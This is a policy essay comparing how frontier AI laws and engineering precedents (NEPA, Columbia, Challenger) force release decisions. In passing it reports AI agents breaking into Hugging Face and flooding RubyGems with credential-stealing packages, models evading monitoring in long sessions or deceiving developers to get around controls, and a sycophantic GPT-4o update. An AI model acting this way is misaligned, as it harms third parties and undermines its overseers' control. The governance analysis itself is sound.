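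California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2024, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach". An earlier draft, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement.

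In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that they brought the law into line with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

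The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand information, examine models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that Elon Musk's company signed only the safety chapter and that Meta has not signed at all. Meta must still obey the Act, but it can show its compliance in another way.

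The table covers the largest developers, which in the two American laws means companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Offering outsiders a new or "substantially modified" model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Putting one of the most advanced models on the EU market (presumed above 10²⁵ operations), or materially changing it |
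| Question | What did the developer find when it assessed catastrophic risk? | The same | Are the model's systemic risks acceptable? |
| Who answers | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Deadline | By launch | By launch | Before launch |
| Recipient | The public | The public | The AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| Internal use | Regular summaries of any risk assessments, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | The same, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | The Code covers it, but the Act may not reach a model that is never sold in the EU |
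| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the European maximum is €300 million.

### Publishing a risk and accepting it

Suppose a developer's tests suggest that a determined user could get its model to help with a biological weapon. *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's collection of AI laws, requires the developer to publish a summary of that result "before, or concurrently with" the model's launch, so the developer may do both at the same time.

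California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. If the framework gives that decision to a named committee, skipping the committee breaks the law. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on this duty to comply. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. It could relax a rule, launch a model and publish its justification three weeks later. Because the company must comply with what it publishes, its lawyers might also advise it to promise less in the first place.

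Companies that sign the Code accept a stricter duty. Under the Code's safety provisions, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse each one, and determine whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and start again. It may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. This is an action-forcing procedure, a rule that bars an action until someone has answered a specified question on the record, so a company that doesn't answer can't release the model.

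The developer also writes the criteria for an acceptable risk, applies them to its own model and sends the result to the AI Office, which does not have to approve the result before launch. Some conditions make a careless assessment harder. For the main risks, the criteria must include measurable levels of capability, and the developer must allow a margin for error in its tests. It must justify its conclusion in detail, say what would make the justification fail, and describe how it decided to proceed. An executive who wanted to skip a review would then have to explain this to a regulator, which is riskier than telling a colleague that the lawyers have agreed to it.

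Every signatory to the Code must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI could remove persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it chose which risks the framework covered, but it can't remove manipulation from the Code's list. Somebody at the company therefore has to reach a conclusion about manipulation for each new model the Code covers.

A duty to publish can still affect the decision to release. A company that knows it will have to publish an alarming result may fix the problem or delay the launch to avoid embarrassment, though this depends on somebody having run the test. The expected reaction of customers and journalists could then raise a question, unlike in Gary, where people's expectations of how U.S. Steel would react kept one from coming up.

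### Old arguments about labels

These laws would have changed some of the arguments about labels in 2025. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Both states now define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, a factual test, although outsiders usually can't check the figure. The Code exempts models that are about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment, which might have covered GPT-4.1. A developer that uses this exemption must justify doing so to the AI Office.

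Google's 22-day delay in publishing a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably break SB 53 today. A company in Google's position might argue that an "experimental" release is exempt, because the law does not count making a model available to others "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it as deployment. That argument would be weak for a model that anyone could use for free, but stronger for a preview with a few hundred business customers.

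### One update under three laws

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue sells a frontier model in California, New York and Europe. In March 2027 its engineers train the model further and give it tools that let it work unattended for days. They start using the new version themselves immediately, and customers will get it in June under the old name. A safety researcher suspects that the model tries to get around its monitoring in very long sessions, but none of the company's tests covers this.

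Neither state law requires anyone to settle her question in March. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, although Stix and colleagues had found that the word could often be read to include internal use. The company's framework must describe how it manages risks from internal use, so it may have promised a review. If it promised one only for a new model, the engineers can carry on. The company must also send each state summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If nobody has assessed the update, the company may have nothing to send about it.

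The Code does slightly better in March. It defines "use" to include the developer's own use, so the company should not proceed unless it considers the risks acceptable. But the company needs to complete a full new assessment only before the update reaches the market. Until then, it can rely on lighter tests at moments it chooses, such as when more people gain access. Those tests could easily miss a problem that appears only after two days of unattended work, as Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview did.

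By June the laws have diverged. In California and New York, the company must publish a new report only if the update counts as "substantially modified", and its own framework describes how it decides that. If it concludes that the update is minor, neither state requires a report or a decision about the risk. If it concludes that the change is substantial, it must publish what it found, but it can still launch unless its framework prohibits that.

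The company must finish a full assessment before launching to European customers. The Code gives further training and access to new tools as examples of changes that can require one, so the company would struggle to call this update minor. The assessment must cover loss of control, another of the four compulsory risks, and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The researcher would then have a reason to raise her suspicion, and somebody would have to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The company could avoid this for a while by launching only in the United States.

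Probably none of the three laws would have forced anyone to decide whether the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users was too sycophantic to release. The state laws deal with catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. Under the Code, developers are supposed to draw on a list of examples that includes risks to public mental health, so a signatory should at least consider flattery. But it could reasonably conclude that flattery does not depend on the advanced capabilities that make a risk "systemic" under the Act.

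### A route from staff to directors

SB 53 also addresses employee concerns that have not reached anyone in authority. A large developer must let certain staff report a danger anonymously and must give the person who reported it monthly updates. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. OpenAI's directors had no source of information this regular in 2022 and 2023, when, by Toner's account, they depended on Altman to tell them what the safety board had approved.

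The route is open only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The researcher in the example would qualify, but an engineer who uses a new model to write code and worries about its access to company systems probably would not, though California's general whistleblower law may protect her. The employee must also believe in good faith that there is a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. An untested suspicion may not be enough, and directors who hear about it at the end of the quarter may not learn of it until after the launch.

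### Which incidents companies must report

Developers must also report some failures. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Signatories of the Code have two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

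The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so. The second condition is valuable because a company can't postpone its report by never making the determination. Anthropic's rule on which internal models belong in its Risk Reports has no such safeguard.

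The laws' definitions of a reportable incident are weaker than their reporting deadlines. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that three of California's four categories require physical harm or enormous damage. A model that escapes its developer's control counts only if it causes death or injury. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is hard for a developer to judge. An AI agent that broke out of a test and attacked another company would often fall outside all four categories. New York uses the same definition.

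A California executive order directs state officials to recommend a better definition. The Institute for Law & AI wants one based on observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is hurt. It also wants full quarterly risk reports instead of the summaries on internal use, because a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing its risks less thoroughly.

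The European duty to report depends on the definition of "serious incident", which legislators wrote for AI systems, meaning products built for particular uses. They did not adapt the definition when they added rules for the underlying models after ChatGPT appeared. It covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, only harm to property plausibly fit, and "property" in this context seems to mean physical objects, so the Act, read literally, may not have required a report.

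The Commission's guidelines and the Code both add serious cybersecurity breaches. Neither binds a court, but the Institute finds their reading persuasive, because the reports exist to inform regulators of dangers they can't see for themselves. That is a good argument about the law's purpose, but amending the definition would be safer, since a company that prefers not to report can point to the literal text.

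It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that a company never releases. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and because OpenAI released it to the public on July 9, the AI Office had a clearer claim to a report. If the internal model had acted alone, the Act might not have applied.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but not the May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain this. If OpenAI's lawyers considered the RubyGems incident and concluded that the duty did not apply, they made a decision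 that others can dispute. If the question never reached them, the uncertain definition may have contributed to that.

### Evidence of compliance

The European Commission says most developers of the largest models have signed the Code and are implementing it. Its AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with them since 2025 and still prefers to check compliance this way, so its new powers may change little at first. Outsiders can't judge how carefully developers decide that a risk is acceptable, because the full reports go to the AI Office and the public gets at most a summary.

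The office also has to notice when something is missing. When the independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter published it in 2025, they warned that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow frontier developments and consider what they meant for the office's work. They wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. Without staff doing this, a regulator with strong powers can still fail to ask about a model that a company has wrongly treated as exempt.

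### If the government does nothing

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI, but none was law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The proposals differ most in what happens when the government takes no action.

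Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Keeping models unreleased by default is the most cautious option, but it allows nondecisions inside the government. An understaffed office could keep a model off the market by never reviewing the application, without anyone having judged the model dangerous. A deadline would help, but the law would then have to specify whether missing it meant approval or denial.

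Officials who could only accept or reject a developer's plan might, like Oregon's voters, approve one they disliked, so they would need the power to attach conditions.

Hashim and colleagues call Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three, and it has no binding federal safety standards. The July 2026 version would have required risk frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, with duties depending on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Such duties can force a company to examine a risk, but a release could apparently go ahead unless officials acted to stop it.

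Developers could probably also launch models without approval under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, since Hashim and colleagues describe only the MONITOR Act as requiring approval. The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could raise a concern before a launch that outsiders would not hear about until later. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

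None of the three would override stronger state laws. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules on the catastrophic risks it covered. Those risks are the main subject of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

### Cost, delay and paperwork

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the Trump administration has tried to remove obstacles to AI development, including "regulation deemed burdensome", so that the United States can stay ahead of China. The laws already limit the burden. The American laws place their main duties on companies that can easily afford a safety team. The Code lets developers reuse earlier assessments that are still valid, and its drafters assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the EU's computing threshold within a few years.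 If the Commission doesn't raise the threshold, the objection about cost will become stronger.

New York copied most of California's wording, and one system card can satisfy both laws. Supporters of a federal law complain of a patchwork of state rules, which is a fair worry in general but a weak one about these two laws. The states' different deadlines for reporting incidents are a nuisance, but a company can meet the shorter one.

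Delay is a more serious drawback, because customers may have to wait for a useful model while its developer finishes an assessment. The Code eases this slightly by letting a developer acting in good faith send its full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report containing its reasons for proceeding. The developer still has to make the decision before launch.

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Code contain few fixed technical rules. Developers set their own risk thresholds, and New York's new office can add reporting requirements without new legislation. The laws can therefore keep up with the technology, but they also let the companies define much of what they must do. Andrew Freedman, who runs an organisation called Fathom, says AI moves too fast for legislators to write "the perfect rules" and freeze them, an objection that applies less to laws with so few fixed rules.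 In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he favours competing independent verifiers who are accountable for the results.

Critics also complain that companies will fill in forms without thinking harder about risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, replies that the Code's process goes "far beyond current industry practices" and that developers must complete it before major deployment decisions. To do so, someone must at least reach a conclusion and endorse the reasons for it.

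The objection applies better to a less noticed part of the RAISE Act. From January, large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, and the penalty is $1,000 for each day it is missing. This is the only requirement in the two state laws that looks like an action-forcing procedure of this kind, but the statement has to give only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. A developer could complete it accurately without anyone having considered whether the model was safe.

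## Environmental review and the Columbia shuttle: what forces a decision in other fields

The best-known action-forcing procedure is in the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on January 1, 1970. The law requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project in writing before going ahead. NASA's space shuttle programme also had formal reviews, but in January 2003 they did not make managers consider whether to photograph the damaged wing of the shuttle Columbia, although engineers asked for pictures three times.

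### The impact statement

NEPA applies to proposals for "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". These include private projects that need federal money or approval, such as a mine on public land. A responsible official must produce an environmental impact statement for each proposal. The current wording, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, requires the statement to cover the reasonably foreseeable effects, any harm the agency could not avoid, and a reasonable range of alternatives, including any environmental harm from doing nothing.

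The duty to compare alternatives limits the proposer's agenda control. An agency that wants a road through a marsh can't offer its preferred route as the only choice. But the alternatives must meet the "purpose and need" of the proposal, which the agency usually defines. If it defines the purpose as carrying cars across the marsh, it can leave out a railway.

The agency publishes a draft statement and invites comments. The U.S. Code requires the statement and other agencies' comments to "accompany the proposal through the existing agency review processes", so a wildlife agency's objection is more likely to reach the official who decides. People the project would harm can sue if the agency skipped the statement or did it badly, and a judge can block the project until the agency fixes the problem.

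Most federal actions never get a full environmental impact statement. Agencies list kinds of action that normally have no significant effect, such as repainting an office, called categorical exclusions. They write a shorter assessment when they are unsure whether an effect will be significant. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported an estimate that exclusions covered about 95% of reviews and that fewer than 1% led to a full statement. But the agency decides whether its own project fits the list, much as OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Agencies are generally supposed to check for unusual circumstances, such as a rare species on the site, which gives a worried biologist a chance to raise concerns.

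### A ski resort and a railway

NEPA can require an agency to study a harm but not to avoid it. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed this in 1989 in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, a dispute over a ski resort on national forest land in Washington State. Opponents feared for the valley's mule deer, and a lower court had ruled that the Forest Service needed a complete plan for reducing the damage and a worst-case analysis. The Supreme Court rejected both requirements. It held that NEPA's "action-forcing" procedures ensure a "hard look" at the consequences but prevent only "uninformed" decisions, not "unwise" ones. The Forest Service could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the whole herd, as long as it had studied and disclosed that loss first.

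According to HistoryLink, the resort's backers abandoned the project in 1995 for financial and logistical reasons, so its failure to open is poor evidence that environmental review stops bad projects.

In 2025 the Supreme Court gave agencies more freedom over which questions they study. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah that would mainly carry crude oil. An appeals court had faulted the federal Surface Transportation Board for not considering the effects of upstream and downstream projects, such as oil wells and refineries. Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* reports that the justices ruled 8–0 for the board because those projects were separate in time and place. Judges must now defer to an agency's choices about scope, alternatives and detail within a "broad zone of reasonableness",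 according to Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA*. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes that even if a judge finds a review inadequate, the approval may stand while the agency corrects it.

The ruling is defensible on practical grounds, since the agency had already written more than 3,600 pages and had no power over oil drilling. But the line was meant mainly to help companies sell more oil, so the ruling let the agency leave out the effects that many opponents cared about most. The agency's lawyers can now set the scope of a review with less fear that a judge will reopen the question.

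### What forced review costs and changes

Good evidence supports the complaints about delay. The White House Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees NEPA, reported in 2020 that impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 had taken agencies an average of 4.5 years. Final statements averaged 661 pages. The medians were lower, at 3.5 years and 447 pages, because some very large reviews raised the averages. In 2023 Congress set a deadline of two years, which agencies can extend, and a limit of 150 pages for most statements.

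It is less clear how much of the delay NEPA itself causes. Large projects also need money, land and other permits, and the time an agency spends waiting for a developer to send information counts toward the length of the review. In a 2022 study of about 41,000 Forest Service decisions, the legal scholar John Ruple and colleagues attributed much of the delay to tight budgets, staff turnover and slow applicants. Critics can reply that some developers never propose a project because they expect years of review and lawsuits. No count includes those projects, and they are as hard to study as the Gary residents who kept quiet about the smoke.

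The benefits are even harder to measure. The Government Accountability Office found that agencies kept little data on what reviews cost and that the evidence of their benefits was largely qualitative. The political scientist Serge Taylor, in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), thought much of the effect came early. Agencies had to hire biologists and other specialists to write the statements, and these people argued for changes while a project was still being designed. If so, comparing a finished statement with the final decision would miss much of what NEPA achieves, but the law's defenders would also be relying partly on changes that were poorly documented.

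### Three requests for a picture

Columbia took off on January 16, 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how hot air entered through the hole during the return on February 1 and melted the wing's structure. The shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

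Engineers saw the strike on film the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. The military could photograph a shuttle in orbit, and NASA staff and a contractor made three separate requests for its help:

- On January 17, Bob Page, who chaired the group that reviewed launch film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center.
- On January 21, Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, telephoned Lambert Austin, a shuttle manager in Houston, on behalf of worried employees.
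- Later that day, Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, e-mailed an engineering manager: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

Rocha's team did not take its request for pictures to the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight. The engineers had received little guidance from it and felt more comfortable with their own engineering managers. As a result, the people running the flight saw the pictures as something engineers would like to have rather than something the mission needed. Hale and Austin contacted defence officials who were not the designated contacts, without first asking Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team.

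Ham learned of the calls on January 22. She asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and they said no. She did not ask Rocha's team. At 8:30 that morning, NASA cancelled the request it had made to the military less than 90 minutes earlier.

Ham had some reasons to think the pictures were unnecessary. Foam had hit shuttles before without causing a disaster, and an engineer whom managers trusted told them that this strike would require only repairs after landing. But he was an expert on the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, not on the panels along the wing's edge. Turning the shuttle so that the military could see the wing would also have interrupted experiments. According to one person's notes, she thought "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it".

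The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later asked NASA to examine that belief. NASA found that by working around the clock, staff could have launched the shuttle Atlantis by February 10, five days before Columbia's crew would have run out of the canisters that cleaned their air. The board called a rescue "challenging but feasible" if managers had learned of the danger within the first week. In its scenario, NASA assumed that the pictures would be inconclusive and that astronauts would find the hole on a spacewalk. Pictures alone might therefore not have saved the crew, but they were the obvious first step.

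### A "mandatory need"

A contractor's manager told the other co-chair of the damage team that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". Nobody explained what this meant. When investigators later asked, most team members shrugged, according to the board's day-by-day account, *Decision-making during the flight*. The engineers apparently had to show that the damage was bad to get the pictures they needed to find out how bad it was.

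They also mistook the refusal for a final answer to their own request. It was partly an answer to Hale's, and Ham later said she had not known that the team wanted pictures. Rocha drafted an e-mail that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and quoted the line "If it's not safe, say so" from NASA's own safety posters. He showed it to a colleague but didn't send it, because he did not want to bypass the chain of command.

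On January 24 the damage team presented its analysis to so many engineers that some stood in the hallway. Its computer model had predicted that the damage would go deeper than the tiles, but the team had discounted this because the model usually exaggerated. The debris was about 400 times larger than the pieces Boeing had used to test the model. The team stressed the uncertainty but concluded that it had found no danger to the flight. It had considered adding a slide saying that it wanted pictures, but dropped the idea.

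An hour later a manager summarised the briefing for Ham's team without the charts. He mentioned the uncertainty, but when Ham asked whether the damage would only mean repairs after landing, he agreed that it would. The official minutes omitted the foam strike. NASA's safety staff attended such meetings but mostly listened and agreed. Their funding came largely from the shuttle programme, which they were supposed to check.

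Ham's cancellation was a negative decision, but the Mission Management Team's failure to consider whether the engineers needed pictures to judge the damage was a nondecision. The evidence is much better than in any of the AI cases, because investigators had more than 30,000 documents and 200 formal interviews. Rocha's e-mails show that the concern existed before the accident. The undefined "mandatory" test, deference to the chain of command and the belief that foam was harmless helped keep it from the people who could act. NASA had sought outside pictures before, in the early 1980s, when engineers were worried about missing tiles.

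### The night before Challenger

Seventeen years earlier, NASA had lost the shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven after a long argument about whether to launch. On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch the next morning. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, feared the cold would harden the rubber O-rings sealing the joints and let hot gas escape. They recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the O-rings on the coldest earlier flight.

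NASA officials objected strongly. One of them, George Hardy, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice, so Thiokol could have stopped the launch. Instead, its managers left the call to confer, and one told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then withdrew its recommendation.

Lund later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Before that evening, Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready. Lund said he did not notice the reversal until days later. The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger lingering guilt and lessons learned* reports that Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager at the time, still thinks the burden was impossible to meet, because "you have to show that it's going to fail".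 Five of the seals held even on the day of the accident, as the physicist and commission member Richard Feynman pointed out, so any proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

Suppose the evidence leaves a 10% chance of disaster. If engineers must prove that the launch is unsafe, they will fail, because a safe flight is nine times as likely, and the launch will go ahead by default. It will be stopped by default if managers must prove that it is safe, because they can't do so with a one-in-ten chance of killing the crew. The same evidence can therefore lead to either decision, depending on who has the burden of proof.

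Thiokol and the NASA officials on the call discussed the danger and made a decision, though a disastrous one. The nondecision was higher up, among the senior officials responsible for the launch. Stanley Reinartz, a NASA project manager, chose not to tell them about the discussion, though his deputy thought they should know. They also didn't know that the seals had been under a formal launch constraint since July 1985. The constraint blocked launches unless it was waived, and Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, had waived it six times in a row. He could do this without the people who approved the launch hearing about it. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

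The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA require pictures of every shuttle in orbit as standard. Engineers would then no longer have to prove that a picture was necessary. The board also recommended that an independent technical authority control all waivers of technical requirements, which would mean that project managers could no longer waive a requirement on their own projects.

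### What would carry over to AI releases

NEPA covers an AI company's decision to release a model only if a federal agency is funding or approving it, but parts of both systems could work inside a company. A standing requirement is the easiest part to copy. Like Rocha, the testers who had doubts about OpenAI's April 2025 update had a suspicion but no proof. If OpenAI had required a sycophancy test for every update, nobody would have had to justify asking for one.

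A developer that changes a model every few weeks can't spend years on each review. It would need exclusions for small changes, and its staff would argue about what counts as small. Frequent releases also quickly build a record without serious harm, which can be reassuring. NASA had kept flying after an earlier foam strike partly because 112 flights had produced no serious damage, a rationale that Ham herself called "lousy" during Columbia's flight. But a shorter review is easier to defend if the developer can quickly withdraw the model, unless the model could do irreversible harm on its first day.

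NEPA relies on outsiders to read the draft environmental review, object and sue. But AI companies have to keep some test results secret, and outsiders can't comment on a model they don't know exists. A regulator or an independent reviewer with access to the results would have to take the public's place. Secrecy can also mislead the people in charge. Nobody in Columbia's operational chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's cameras could do, yet managers still dismissed the idea of photographing the shuttle in orbit, partly because earlier pictures had been poor.

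Impact statements work best for effects that someone can name, such as the loss of a deer herd, and less well for harms that are hard to specify. *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* recounts that the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled more than ten million gallons of oil in Alaska while the Supreme Court was preparing its opinion on the ski resort. The justices still held that agencies need not analyse the worst case. The Council on Environmental Quality had already replaced its worst-case rule with a duty to consider unlikely catastrophes if credible scientific evidence supported them. There may be little such evidence about a new kind of AI model until people have used it.

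A photograph can reveal damage that engineers failed to predict. Rocha's team concentrated on the tiles and the landing-gear door, but a good picture of the wing might have shown the hole in its front edge. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is probably limited use under close monitoring. The comparison is imperfect because the military could have photographed the wing within days, while a model's rarest failures may take weeks of use to appear.

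## Which procedures bring release questions to a decision

If NASA had routinely photographed shuttles in orbit, Rodney Rocha would not have had to beg for a picture of Columbia. An AI company can likewise require people to answer a question whether or not anyone raises it. The procedure that would help depends on what kept the question from coming up, which varied considerably between the AI cases.

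| Case | Concern | Obstacle | Default outcome | What forced a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Did the model need a safety review? | Altman's disputed statement that the lawyers had exempted it | Release without a review | Murati's call to the general counsel, by one account |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Outsiders could not see the safety results | The label "experimental" | No report until Google chose to publish one | Unclear; Google published after 22 days and several press enquiries |
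| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | The model flattered users | No sycophancy test that could block a launch | Launch on the strength of other tests | Users' complaints after the launch |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Were the safeguards good enough for heavy internal use? | OpenAI's reading of "in conjunction with" | Internal use, with monitoring after the fact | No public decision on this model; OpenAI put stricter controls on Astra six months later |
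| Claude Mythos Preview, February 2026 | The model might misbehave in very long sessions | A one-day limit on the review | Wide internal use with long sessions barely tested | Incidents during internal use |
| Anthropic's outsourced cyber tests, January to July 2026 | Were the tests cut off from the internet? | No duty to check, and perhaps nobody who had thought to ask | Tests ran on the assumption that they were | OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into Hugging Face |

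No public evidence shows that a scheduled step in any company's process raised one of these questions before people were using the model. Murati came closest, but she was checking on her own initiative. The six cases can't show how common this is, because each became public after something went wrong or someone complained. Cases found this way leave out most questions that companies handled well and any that nobody noticed.

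### Explicit decisions in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back before the public could object to them. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported. This negative decision was awkward to announce because OpenAI's developer conference was the next day. But according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), OpenAI will build later versions of GPT-6 from the same base model, so it kept most of its work.

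The blocking alignment evaluations were then only weeks old. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3, lists them among the protections for the original GPT-6 Astra. It is unclear whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed them or managers weighed the results as a whole. The difference matters because a fixed rule would stop a later model with the same faults, while managers with a deadline might judge it more leniently.

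OpenAI released the next version in November. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on internal deployment, and *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published a day later, sets out different safeguards for research, internal use and release. OpenAI now treats internal use as a separate subject, at least in its published documents.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays at once on November 30, and some news reports confused them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a six-week pause in releasing the latest model. Anthropic had actually delayed the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Separately, it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the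 automated filters that detect misuse. It had also limited staff use of one frontier model while it continued testing. A company could decide carefully about any one of these steps and neglect the other two.

StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces Amodei's full explanation of the training delay. No incident had prompted it; Anthropic had decided that it "would require a higher standard of alignment and security than we had". He added that the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This leaves it uncertain whether training will start by default. If it starts in January unless someone objects, the doubters will have to make their case, as Thiokol's engineers did before the Challenger launch. If it starts only once a named person has confirmed that Anthropic meets the new standard,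 the people who want to train will have to make the case.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, which probably explains most of the difference. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have been busy with later stages of training anyway, which outsiders can't rule out.

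Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This part of the announcement was less prominent but may matter more. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up as AI began to automate AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which would postpone the two milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, according to the model behind Lifland's estimates. The estimated delays are all medians of very wide ranges.

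The 14-day wait gives people time to raise a concern, but as Lotz describes it, nobody has to answer a question before the wait ends. Researchers could start using the model on the fifteenth day even if no one had looked at it. Anthropic could make the wait an action-forcing procedure by requiring a written finding on the model's safety within the 14 days.

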